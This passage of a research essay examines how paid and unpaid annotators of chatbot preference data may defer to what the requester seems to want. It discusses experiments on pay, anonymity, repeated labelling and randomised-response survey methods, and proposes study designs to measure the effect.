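People also have to take in what their data is for. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) ran two experiments in which some participants could choose whether their decisions in the ultimatum game would train an AI, and could read about how this would work. Most agreed to the training, and most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. A longer explanation did not lead to more reading or a larger effect than a short one.

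Treiman and colleagues concluded that telling people about AI training changes their behaviour only if they engage with the information. But participants chose whether to read it, and people who care about fairness may be more likely both to read it and to reject a bad offer. Comparing everyone who had the chance to read it with everyone who did not would be more convincing, because the researchers controlled who had that chance.

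If the conclusion is right, it matters for developers who combine labels from paid annotators with ratings from ordinary chatbot users. Annotators on a long contract usually know that they are training a model, and they see repeated reminders of this in their guidelines. Many users who click a thumbs-up button have probably never read how the company uses their ratings. The two groups could therefore rate the same answers differently even if they had the same tastes and nobody was trying to please the company.

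## Comparing paid with unpaid and named with anonymous annotators

Paid annotators need the requester's approval, while people who rate a chatbot's answers without pay have no income at stake. If a developer compares the two kinds of label, requester-pleasing is only one possible explanation for any difference, because money also affects who does the work, how long they stay and how carefully they judge.

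### Searching for planets with and without pay

Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, gave Mechanical Turk workers a task from Planet Hunters, a website where volunteers look for planets around other stars. A planet that passes in front of its star dims it slightly. People examine a graph of the star's brightness over about 35 days and draw a box around any dip that might be a planet. The researchers chose 1,000 graphs that volunteers had already examined. They knew the right answers because 250 contained simulated dips and the rest, as far as anyone knew, had none.

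The researchers randomly assigned 356 workers to be paid by the minute, by the graph or by the box. After a pilot, they set the rates to make hourly earnings similar across the three groups, and workers earned between $4.80 and $5.58 an hour. Pay did not depend on accuracy.

| Group | Boxes per graph | Boxes that were correct | Dips found | Seconds per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% | 50 |
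| Workers, 8 cents a minute | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 35 |
| Workers, 3.31 cents a graph | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% | 21 |
| Workers, 1.97 cents a box | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% | 28 |

Mao and colleagues concluded that workers on a suitable pay scheme can be about as accurate as volunteers. The comparison among the three groups of paid workers is more useful here because workers were randomly assigned to them. Those paid per box drew 41% more boxes than those paid by the minute, although both groups earned almost exactly $4.80 an hour. The pilot had shown the same bias at different pay rates. The researchers had suggested beforehand that workers paid per box might subconsciously "see" more planets without being overtly dishonest.

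An annotator who believes that hedged answers get batches approved is in a similar position, because one kind of answer seems to pay better. But the planet hunters knew the rate for each box, while annotators usually have to guess what will earn approval. The requester also wanted correct boxes rather than many boxes. The experiment therefore shows that money can shift ambiguous judgements, without showing that the workers were trying to please anyone.

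The comparison with volunteers is weaker. Volunteers had a different tutorial and sometimes answered extra questions, which may explain part of the extra time they took. They ranged from people who visited the site once to amateur astronomers who wrote their own analysis software. On the easiest graphs, their boxes were correct less often than those of workers paid by the minute or by the graph. On the hardest graphs, their boxes were correct more often than those of workers paid by the graph or by the box. Perhaps casual visitors made careless mistakes on easy graphs and enthusiasts persevered with hard ones. If so, the pattern has more to do with who the volunteers were than with pay.

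Planet hunting has right answers, so the researchers could tell which group was more accurate. But if volunteers preferred the direct answer about ibuprofen and paid annotators preferred the hedged one, the labels alone would not show which group was departing from its own judgement.

### Who works for nothing

Unpaid workers can leave as soon as they lose interest or find that they are doing badly. *Quizz* (2015) compared unpaid users with paid workers answering quiz questions. Unpaid users who knew little about the subject tended to drop out, while paid workers who knew little carried on, whether they were paid by the answer or by the hour. The most accurate paid worker was right 68% of the time. In effect, dropout selected for competence among the unpaid users but not among the paid workers.

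Taste could similarly affect which visitors keep comparing answers. Those who dislike reading long answers about tax will soon stop, and the ones who remain may be people who like long answers. Annotators on a contract have to keep reading even if they dislike long answers.

Paid workers leave too, but for different reasons. Many in the planet experiment said they stopped because they were unsure of the quality of their work, and some were afraid that the requester would reject it. Mao and colleagues learned that workers who don't know how a requester decides what to reject often submit only a little work at first to see whether it is accepted. The people who label most for a new requester may therefore be those most confident that they know what it wants.

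Munir and colleagues claim in their review that volunteers are often more accurate on specialised material, and they attribute this to interest in the work itself. They cite three papers. Judging by their titles, one is about computer dialogue about images and another is about algorithmic discrimination. The third, by Shaun Wallace and colleagues, does concern paid and unpaid contributors. According to the review, it showed that people with direct experience of a subject were more accurate than paid crowdworkers. Their experience could explain that result even if pay made no difference.

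Votes on public chatbot comparison sites are even harder to compare with paid labels. A visitor typically types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Paid annotators usually judge prompts that someone else wrote, so they have to imagine why a person is asking about ibuprofen, for example, while a visitor who asks already knows. If visitors also ask more programming questions than the requester's prompts contain, the two sets of labels could differ even if everyone had the same tastes. Researchers should at least choose the pairs of answers themselves and give both groups the same ones.

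Some volunteers also have their own causes. A campaigner for patient safety has a reason to vote for hedged medical answers on every visit, and an enthusiast may recognise a favourite model by its style and vote for it. The campaigner is teaching the model, as Farid does, and needs no pay to do it. Unpaid people can also want to please. Orne's "good subject" wanted the study to succeed, and many Planet Hunters volunteers presumably want to help the astronomers. Removing pay may lower λ, the weight an annotator gives to the requester's wishes, but there is no reason to expect it to fall to zero.

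### Crossing recruitment with pay

A researcher can separate the effect of pay from the effect of who signs up by varying the two independently. The researcher recruits half of the annotators through an appeal for volunteers and half through an advertisement for paid work. After they accept, the researcher randomly assigns the annotators within each half either to work unpaid or to receive money if the requester approves their labels.

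The invented figures below show how often each group would choose the direct answer on ibuprofen. In this example, everyone believes the requester wants hedging. Volunteers lean more strongly towards the direct answer (u = 0.8) than people who applied for the job (u = 0.4), and λ is 0 without pay and 0.8 with it.

| Recruited through | Unpaid | Paid on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal for volunteers | 69% | 50% |
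| Job advertisement | 60% | 40% |

A researcher who compared ordinary volunteers with ordinary paid annotators would find a 29-point gap (69% versus 40%). Pay accounts for only about 20 of those points. The rest comes from recruitment, which the researcher could confirm by comparing volunteers and job applicants on the same terms.

The unpaid volunteers and the job applicants working for approval represent the two kinds of dataset that developers have. Paying some volunteers shows how payment affects people who would have worked without it. The job applicants who work unpaid matter most to a developer that buys its labels, because they show how its usual annotators would judge with no income at stake.

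That group is also the hardest to create. Breaking a promise of payment would be unfair, and would make people angry enough to change their labels. The researcher can instead pay people the advertised fee as soon as they accept, tell them that their choices won't affect it, and then ask for the labels. For a fair comparison, some volunteers should receive the same fee in advance. Comparing those volunteers with others who receive nothing would show whether a gift of money affects labels by itself, for instance by making people feel obliged.

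Annotators who are paid in advance may leave early, so the researcher should ask for a short, fixed set of pairs, count everyone who leaves, and check whether the groups lose similar numbers. A longer task would introduce the selection effect that *Quizz* describes.

Paid workers may hurry, and their carelessness could also be mistaken for deference. In the table, haste alone could explain the fall from 69% to 50% among volunteers, but not the fall from 60% to 40% among job applicants, because careless answers would pull the rate toward 50%, not past it. A more specific check is to add a demand treatment to each group. If pay makes annotators follow a stated expectation more closely, whichever direction it points, then pay has raised λ.

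The table is based on a very large effect. If payment raised λ by only 0.12, the value implied by the average response to the weak demand treatment, job applicants would move from 60% to 57%. A researcher would then need about 4,500 independent labels in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 pairs per person and a correlation of 0.05 between one person's labels, this would require about 440 annotators per group.

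### A hidden name and a hidden record

Researchers can also keep pay the same and change what the requester can see. An annotator can be anonymous because the requester doesn't know their name or because it can't tell which answers are theirs. A crowdworker may appear to the requester only as a string of letters and numbers, but the requester can still look at each answer, reject it, and lower the approval rate that decides which jobs the worker can get next. An annotator whose name the requester knows may work through a company that pools everyone's labels before passing them on, so the requester can't tell which labels that annotator gave.

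Hiding the name protects people from embarrassment, but annotators who fear rejection need protection from the record. Experiments in economics have mostly tested embarrassment.

In surveys, people tend to report more drug use and other stigmatised behaviour when they fill in a form alone than when an interviewer asks them. Most annotators already work alone at a screen, so they have this kind of privacy. Preferring a direct answer about painkillers is also not shameful. Annotators may want to hide that their preferences differ from the client's, but working alone does not hide this from a client who reads every answer.

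### Experiments on being watched

Participants in laboratory games often give money away, and some economists suspect they do it because the researcher will know if they don't. Earlier tests had given mixed results, and their methods differed in so many ways that it was difficult to isolate the effect of anonymity. Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You!*, therefore used three of the most common games and varied only whether the experimenter could connect people with their decisions. They found no significant effect on generosity or other prosocial behaviour in any of the games.

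The three null results are good evidence against a large effect, since an explanation specific to one game would not account for all of them. Bolton and colleagues (1998) also found no evidence for the anonymity explanation in a direct test with the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to share. However, a non-significant result does not rule out a small effect, which can change which of two closely matched chatbot answers is preferred.

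Tax experiments seem a likelier place to find an effect of anonymity, because participants know that honesty is the respectable choice. In *Enhanced anonymity in tax experiments does not affect compliance* (Kogler, Olsen and Bogaers, 2020), 131 students earned an income over 12 rounds and decided how much of the tax to pay. One group followed the usual procedure, in which students signed up with their student number, an experimenter showed each one to a cubicle, and the doors stayed open. Other students had more anonymity at sign-up, during the task and when they collected their money. They felt more anonymous but paid the same share of their tax as the first group.

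With 131 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.49 SD between the two groups, or perhaps slightly less because each person made 12 decisions. On the scale of the choice formula, 0.49 SD would turn an even split between two answers into 71% against 29%. The result is therefore reassuring about tax experiments that look for large effects, but it is little evidence about preference labels. Kogler and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which people who had a week to decide at home paid less tax than people in the laboratory. They may have paid less because the experimenter was absent, but the people at home also had more time and could talk to friends.

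Two other studies went further and protected each answer with random noise, so that even someone who saw it could not tell what the person had done. Franzen and Pointner (2012), in *Anonymity in the dictator game revisited*, ran two experiments with 290 people in total. Compared with a standard double-blind procedure, in which the experimenter cannot tell who gave what, the noise reduced giving to negligible amounts. They concluded that people give in order to look fair to the recipient and the experimenter. Because the noise hid the decision from both, the result cannot show how much of the giving was meant to look fair to the experimenter.

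Thielmann, Heck and Hilbig (2016), in *Anonymity and incentives*, studied trust in 1,267 online participants. Each had €3 and could keep it or send it to a stranger, who would receive three times as much and decide how much to return. One group imagined the situation. Another played for real money, paid out by a survey company that didn't know the rules of the game, so nobody could infer a participant's choice from the payment. A third group imagined the situation, with random noise added to their answers. Trust was about the same in the first two groups and lower in the third.

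These studies suggest that people may behave differently when nobody could ever know what they chose, even if ordinary anonymity makes little difference. But the studies used games and imagined situations in which nobody's future work was at stake. A crowdworker with a 99% approval rate has a good deal to lose, and none of the five studies changed anything like an approval record.

### Cutting the link, and what happens to care

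A test for annotators would hide names in both groups and vary only whether the requester can trace labels to a worker. Half of the annotators work under the usual conditions, where the requester can inspect and reject each label. For the other half, a separate company pays the full fee on completion, removes the worker identifiers, and shuffles the labels together before sending them to the requester. The researcher then asks annotators how far they believed the requester could trace their answers, as Kogler and colleagues did for each stage of their experiment. If the two groups give similar replies, the promise of untraceability did not convince anyone, and similar labels would not show that traceability has no effect.

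The main difficulty is that the record also makes people careful. Annotators who cannot lose money for a bad answer may read less closely. Similarly, workers in Chandler and Kapelner's study marked cells less accurately when they were told their labels would be discarded.

Suppose annotators choose the direct answer about ibuprofen 40% of the time when the requester can trace their labels, and 50% of the time when it cannot. They may prefer the direct answer and feel freer to say so, or they may have stopped reading and be clicking at random. Carelessness could not explain a rise to 60%, because random clicking only moves the rate toward 50%. Researchers should therefore look most closely at pairs where the majority choice changes, though there may be few of these if most annotators defer only a little.

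Requesters can keep some accountability without judging anyone's opinion. Mao and colleagues never tied pay to accuracy, but they made workers spend at least five seconds on each graph, allowed no more than eight boxes, and ended the session after three minutes of inactivity. A company that pools preference labels could apply similar rules. It could also include pairs in which one answer contains an obvious error, withhold pay from people who miss too many of these errors, and tell annotators in advance that no other pair can affect their pay. Annotators would then have a reason to read everything, because they would not know where the errors were. Some might still worry that an unpopular choice would count as an error, so the company should use only errors that nobody could dispute, such as a dose ten times too high.

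### Admitting it without giving oneself away

Another approach leaves the labels and their records unchanged and protects only the answers to a follow-up question: "In this batch, did you ever choose an answer because you thought the company wanted it, although you preferred the other?" Annotators may worry about openly admitting this to the party that pays them. Two survey research methods let them answer without revealing what they did.

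In randomised response, chance forces some people to say yes. Each annotator privately thinks of a friend's birthday. If it falls in January, February or March, the annotator says yes whatever the truth is. Everyone else answers truthfully. About a quarter of people therefore have to say yes and three quarters tell the truth. If π is the share who have really deferred to the company, then

share saying yes = 0.25 + 0.75π.

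If 40% say yes, π is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, which is 20%. Nobody can tell whether a particular annotator said yes because they had deferred or because they were born in February. In this example, only half of the annotators who say yes have ever deferred.

Saying no is still the safer choice, because it can never look like an admission. Some people with a friend born in February will refuse to say yes to something they have not done. If a tenth of those with such a friend say no instead, the share saying yes falls to 37.5% and the estimate to 17%, so the method understates how common deference is.

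Thielmann and colleagues used a variant, the crosswise model, that avoids this problem. Participants read two statements together, one that they would keep the €3 and one that they were born in April or May. They then said only whether exactly one was true, or whether both or neither were. The researchers did not know anyone's birthday, but they knew from official statistics that about one in six people are born in those two months, so they could calculate how many people would keep the money. An annotator would see "I chose an answer because I thought the company wanted it" beside a statement about a birthday. The birthday should be a friend's or relative's, since an annotation company may well know its own workers' dates of birth.

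With this method, neither reply is an obvious denial, but people who misunderstand the instructions and answer at random pull the estimate towards 50%. If nobody had ever deferred and 10% of annotators answered at random, the researcher would estimate that 5% had deferred. Researchers can detect this by asking some annotators the same kind of question about something impossible, such as never having used a computer. The estimate for that statement should be zero, so a higher estimate suggests how many people were confused. Confusion may also have contributed to the lower trust that Thielmann and colleagues found with this method, if more than half of the participants trusted the stranger when they answered openly.

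A list experiment needs no random device. One random group of annotators reads four harmless statements, for example that they labelled at the weekend, looked up a word, worked on a phone, and took a break of more than an hour. They report how many are true, but not which. A second group does the same with a fifth statement added, that they chose an answer because they thought the company wanted it. If the first group reports 1.5 true statements on average and the second reports 1.8, the fifth statement must be true of about 30% of the second group.

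The researcher should choose four harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person. An annotator for whom all four are true can admit to the fifth only by reporting five out of five, which reveals their answer. The calculation also assumes that the fifth statement does not change how people count the others, but it may do so if it startles them.

Both methods give much less precise estimates, because the noise that protects each person also obscures the average. The figures in the table hold if 20% of annotators have deferred and are willing to admit it, and if the number of harmless statements true of each annotator has a standard deviation of 1.

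| Method | 95% margin of error with 1,000 annotators | Annotators needed for a margin of 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | ±2.5 points | 1,000 |
| Randomised response with a forced yes | ±4.0 points | 2,700 |
| Crosswise model | ±4.3 points | 3,000 |
| List experiment | ±13 points | 27,000 |

Few companies have 27,000 annotators. InstructGPT had about 40, too few for any of these methods to give a useful figure. The methods suit a large crowdwork platform better, where a researcher could randomly assign annotators to either the open question or the protected one. If 8% admitted deferring when asked openly and 20% did so under protection, the difference would suggest that more than half of those who defer hide it.

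Even a precise estimate would include only the deference that annotators are aware of. Elisabeth, who decided that she had been wrong all along, would truthfully answer no, and so would anyone who responds to cues without noticing. The estimate would also be a share of annotators rather than of labels, since someone who deferred on one pair in 500 answers yes, as does someone who deferred on all of them. Asking only about the last pair would give an estimate of the share of labels, but most annotators may have had no conflict on that pair, so the share would be lower and harder to measure.

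A researcher can ask about the preference itself in a protected way, so that no annotator has to confess to pleasing the company. One group labels the ibuprofen pair in the ordinary way. Another group reads "I prefer the direct answer" beside the statement about a birthday and answers with the crosswise model. If 40% choose the direct answer openly and the protected estimate is 60%, some annotators are probably hiding their preference when they label openly, whether or not they would describe this as pleasing the company. With about 155 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size on a single pair. The protected answers could not replace ordinary labels in training a reward model, because nobody would know which answer any one person preferred. A developer could still collect them on a sample of pairs to find the subjects on which its annotators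 are least candid.

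## Asking the same annotator again

A requester can also compare an annotator's labels with their earlier ones by showing the same pair of answers twice or rewording the question. If someone picks the direct ibuprofen answer on Monday and the hedged one on Thursday, and nothing relevant has changed, they may have no settled preference. Few preference datasets contain deliberate repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases where one person had rated the same or similar material more than once.

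### Two datasets and a 15-point gap

The first dataset comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid 1,500 people £9 an hour to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants typed an opening message, saw replies from up to four models, and scored each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two replies to each further message, and participants scored those too. They had no guidelines on what made a reply good, so this was a descriptive task.

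The second dataset contains judgements of harm rather than preference labels. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States score the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100, using their own values, in a session that typically lasted 65 minutes. A language model wrote 11 versions of a prompt for each topic, from harmless to clearly harmful, and the researchers kept at most two.

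Ghafouri and colleagues used software that turns each prompt into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. They treated two prompts as similar if the measure was at least 0.9 in PRISM, or at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a similar pair as inconsistent if one person's scores for it differed by 15 points or more.

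| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |

### What the percentages count

The two PRISM rates are hard to reconcile: only a fifth of pairs were inconsistent, yet the typical annotator was inconsistent on more than half. The median seems to come from a much larger set described in an appendix, in which 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. From PRISM's published totals, participants must have seen roughly 42,000 pairs of rival replies to the same opening message. If the larger set consists mainly of these, as its size suggests, then most of its "inconsistencies" are cases where someone preferred one model's reply to another's, the kind of preference Kirk and colleagues set out to collect.

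The smaller set has a similar problem. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In 44 of those 65, both replies came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many identical replies received similar scores, so readers cannot calculate a rate from the 44.

In PluriHarms, all 673 comparisons come from just seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of these pairs differed in harm. In one, the first prompt asked how a school records grades, and the second asked what personal details it keeps about pupils. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons, the annotator had given a clearly higher score to the prompt the researchers considered more harmful.

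A stricter count leaves 78 comparisons, or 11.6%. In 47 of them, scores differed by more than 30 points for prompts judged equivalent. In the other 31, the less harmful prompt scored higher by more than 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average scores for these two prompts also differed, though, at 80 and 65, perhaps because the first sounded more like sabotage. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, so the reliability of the rewording check depends on that researcher's judgment.

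### Sorting the 44 repeats

The 44 cases with the same prompt, reply and model are better evidence. Their scores differed by 35 points on average. In the most striking case, one annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
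| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

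We cannot estimate how common genuine preferences are from these percentages, because the researchers selected only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points. An annotator with a firm preference would usually give similar scores and so be left out.

The researchers also sorted the exchanges by content, asking, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about each one. For greetings, they decided that nobody could. They classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual exchanges and none of the other 18. Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but their sorting method would have produced it anyway. The average gap in scores was almost the same for non-attitudes (36.5 points) as for constructed preferences (33.1). A better test would be to draw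 the annotators' attention to one consideration, such as neutrality, and ask them to rate the replies again. Constructed preferences should shift in a predictable direction, while non-attitudes should not.

Even the different scores for the greeting have other possible explanations. Participants may have scored each reply relative to the others on the screen, so the same greeting could score higher beside a poor reply than beside a lively one. Kirk and colleagues also suspect that some participants gave a bad model the top score because it would be more interesting to talk to. In some of the 44 cases, participants may have scored both replies on the same occasion, because a model's two replies to a later message appeared together and could be identical. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues publish include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle,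 some participants may not have moved it.

### Who counts as inconsistent

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. However, they measured consistency across different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, rather than across repeated or reworded prompts. They divided the variation in each annotator's scores within a theme by the variation expected in a random selection of that person's scores, and counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

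This measure can penalise careful judgement. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts with different levels of harm, so an attentive annotator should score them differently. Suppose someone gives five prompts about self-harm scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 because each is worse than the last. Even if they gave the same scores a month later, they would count as inconsistent if their scores on other subjects varied less. Someone who gave all five prompts 100 would look perfectly consistent on that theme. The 13-point gap may therefore partly reflect a difference between people who regard a whole subject as dangerous and people who judge each prompt on its details.

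According to the main text, filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The published 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, but only the 11.3% measures the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators. Drawing from a random half would also change some verdicts, and that comparison would show how much of the 11.3% is due to chance.

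Such a filter could even favour annotators who try to please the requester. An annotator who believes that researchers studying harm want vigilance might give every prompt on a sensitive theme a high score. That person would have a low ratio and stay in the dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Inattention and noise

Inattention could explain many of the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and rated clear cases consistently, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. But they give no figures for those people, and the link with content in PRISM comes partly from their own sorting. They also accept that an annotator who gave 47 to a reply that only repeated the question had probably not read it.

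A second objection is that developers can already handle unreliable labels with better statistical models, for instance by estimating how noisy each annotator is. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that different kinds of inconsistency need different remedies. A developer should discard a non-attitude, but a constructed preference contains some information about what the annotator values, and a clearer question might bring out more. This is a good reply, because a developer who knows that someone's scores vary by 35 points still doesn't know which remedy to use. They also argue that the errors lean towards permissiveness instead of cancelling out, but this argument depends on the doubtful measure behind the 13-point gap.

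### Deliberate repeats

Researchers have more control when they plan the repeats. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and chose the one they would prefer to receive. Three days later they judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the 95% interval is about 57% to 79%, and accounting for differences between the ten people would widen it. Choices of "slightly better" were less stable than choices of "much better".

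Leaving ties aside, we would expect this 68% agreement if people had an 80% chance of choosing their favoured answer each time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. We would also expect it if they had a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. A third round would not distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same answer all three times for 52% of pairs. Over four rounds, the predictions are 41% and 44%, so we would need a great many pairs to tell weak preferences from a mixture of firm preferences and non-attitudes.

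Annotators are much more consistent on some judgements. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in the opposite order, no rating changed by more than one point. However, similarity is easier to judge by a common standard than preference is.

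A changed label can also be a sign of learning. Annotators in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) labelled techniques of social influence in texts, then relabelled some of the texts after more practice. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though still higher than their agreement with one another (about 0.32). In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Each annotator's new scores correlated more closely with the other's new scores (0.68) than with their own first scores. They may have come to understand the task better, but two annotators who had received the same feedback from a requester could converge in the same way.

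Repeating items both within and between sessions helps separate ordinary noise from other changes. Changes within a session give an estimate of the noise, so any additional change between sessions suggests that people changed their minds or that something influenced them in the meantime. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeated six choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants saw each choice twice in every session, and 404 people completed at least three sessions. An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), repeated similar choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

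### When pleasing looks consistent

Asking the same question again can expose unstable answers, but an annotator who always gives the requester what it wants will pass. Ben, who chooses hedged answers because he thinks the company likes caution, will choose them again next month if he still thinks so. Swapping the order of the answers or rewording the user's question gives him no reason to change. If he also chooses the cautious answer to every other medical question, he will seem to have coherent values. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is not enough to show that a label is valid, because an annotator can stick to an unusual interpretation of the criteria. An annotator can also stick to a guess about what the requester wants.

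In the choice formula, one person who answers twice under the same conditions is like two annotators with the same leaning and beliefs. Strong deference can therefore make one person's answers more consistent, just as it can raise agreement between annotators. A developer who kept only the most consistent annotators might then keep those who defer most.

PRISM and PluriHarms could not have revealed requester-pleasing even if every participant had done it, because the requester and the instructions never changed. Kirk and colleagues themselves warn that paid participants may not report their preferences honestly.

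### Changing the cue between occasions

Asking the same annotator again helps detect requester-pleasing if the annotator's belief about what the requester wants changes in between. Suppose Ben labels the ibuprofen pair while he thinks the company wants hedging, then hears that it now expects direct answers and labels the pair again. The table shows the formula's predictions for annotators with u = 0.4 who fully believe each cue and do not remember their first answer.

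| Annotator and cue | Same answer twice | Hedged, then direct | Direct, then hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the requester (λ = 0), any cue | 52% | 24% | 24% |
| Pleases (λ = 0.8), cue stays at hedging | 52% | 24% | 24% |
| Pleases (λ = 0.8), cue changes to directness | 45% | 46% | 9% |
| Pleases strongly (λ = 2), cue stays at hedging | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| Pleases strongly (λ = 2), cue changes to directness | 22% | 76% | 1% |

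The direction in which labels change is more informative than the number that change. With λ = 0.8, the new cue reduces agreement by only 7 points, but changes towards the direct answer become five times as common as changes away from it. With λ = 0.12, as for the weak demand treatment, agreement would stay at 52% even though the share choosing the direct answer rose by 6 points, so a researcher who looked only at consistency would miss the shift.

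Half of the annotators should hear in the first round that the requester expects hedging, and in the second that the requester expects directness. The other half should hear these in the reverse order, so that the effects of practice and tiredness aren't mistaken for an effect of the cue. The guidelines and the question must stay the same in both rounds, because Carla would also be right to change her labels if the company rewrote its guidelines to require direct answers. As in any demand treatment, the new expectation might also persuade some annotators that the expected style is better.

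Memory could hide the effect, because people who recognise a pair may repeat their first answer to seem reliable, especially if they think the requester is checking. If their pay depends on consistency, the easiest way to pass the check is to follow a simple rule such as "choose the cautious answer", so the check might encourage requester-pleasing.

For routine quality control, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. A developer could use the same repeats to test for requester-pleasing by changing the stated expectation between sessions, but 500 would be too few to detect a λ of 0.12. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 1,140 independent repeats, and more if each annotator supplied many of them.

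## Checking labels against what annotators later do

A label that expresses an annotator's preference should predict what the same person chooses when the requester is absent and the choice affects them personally. The test uses these later choices because an annotator who always gives the requester what it wants can look perfectly consistent throughout the job. Suppose Ben labels hedged answers as better, but when he has a question of his own, he uses an assistant that answers directly. His labels then probably do not record which answers he likes to receive.

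### How well a label could predict a choice

Even a sincere label will not predict every later choice, because people do not always repeat their own choices. A researcher therefore needs to measure how often labels match later choices, and how often a person's later choices match each other when the same options come up again. The researcher then subtracts the agreement expected by chance from both rates and divides the first by the second. A score of 100% means that a label predicts a later choice as well as another of the person's later choices would.

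Suppose an annotator clearly prefers the direct answer in half of the pairs (u = 2) and the hedged answer in the other half (u = −2). In private, this annotator picks the preferred answer 88% of the time, so two private choices on the same pair match 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), compared with 50% by chance. The table shows the labels the same annotator might give to a requester who seems to want hedging.

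| Annotator when labelling | Labels that match later choices | Score | Labels favouring the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the requester (λ = 0) | 79% | 100% | 50% |
| Pleases (λ = 0.8) | 77% | 93% | 41% |
| Pleases strongly (λ = 2) | 68% | 63% | 26% |
| Ignores the requester but is careless (θ = 0.5) | 68% | 61% | 50% |

With λ at 0.8, the score hardly falls. Deference makes the labels worse predictors where the annotator likes directness, but better ones where the annotator likes hedging. Carelessness lowers the score about as much as strong deference does. The last column is more useful than the score because this person chooses the direct answer half the time in private. Researchers should check the direction of the labels' errors as well as their frequency.

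### Swiss votes on citizenship

*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compares survey responses with real behavior on a subject where people have reason to hide their views. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's characteristics, such as age, sex, origin, education and language skills, and then voted in secret. Because the researchers knew what the leaflets contained, they could estimate how much each characteristic affected the result. The rejection rate for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants was 15 to 19 percentage points higher than for similar applicants from the Netherlands.

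In 2014, 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities judged invented applicants with randomly chosen characteristics. Each person saw one of five formats. The format that best matched the real votes showed two applicants side by side in a table, and people accepted or rejected each of them. Across 21 effects, its estimates differed from those in the real votes by 2 points on average and 9 at most. It reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly.

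As an upper benchmark, the study also fitted a model to the votes themselves, and its predictions correlated 0.58 with the actual share of votes against each applicant. Predictions from the best survey format correlated 0.44, about three quarters as much. The survey was much worse at predicting the overall rejection rate. It implied that voters would reject 21% of the applicants, but they had rejected 37%. This error matters less for preference labels, because an annotator who has to pick one of two answers cannot approve both. Those labels are used to measure the effect of a feature such as hedging, which corresponds to the effect of an applicant's origin in the study.

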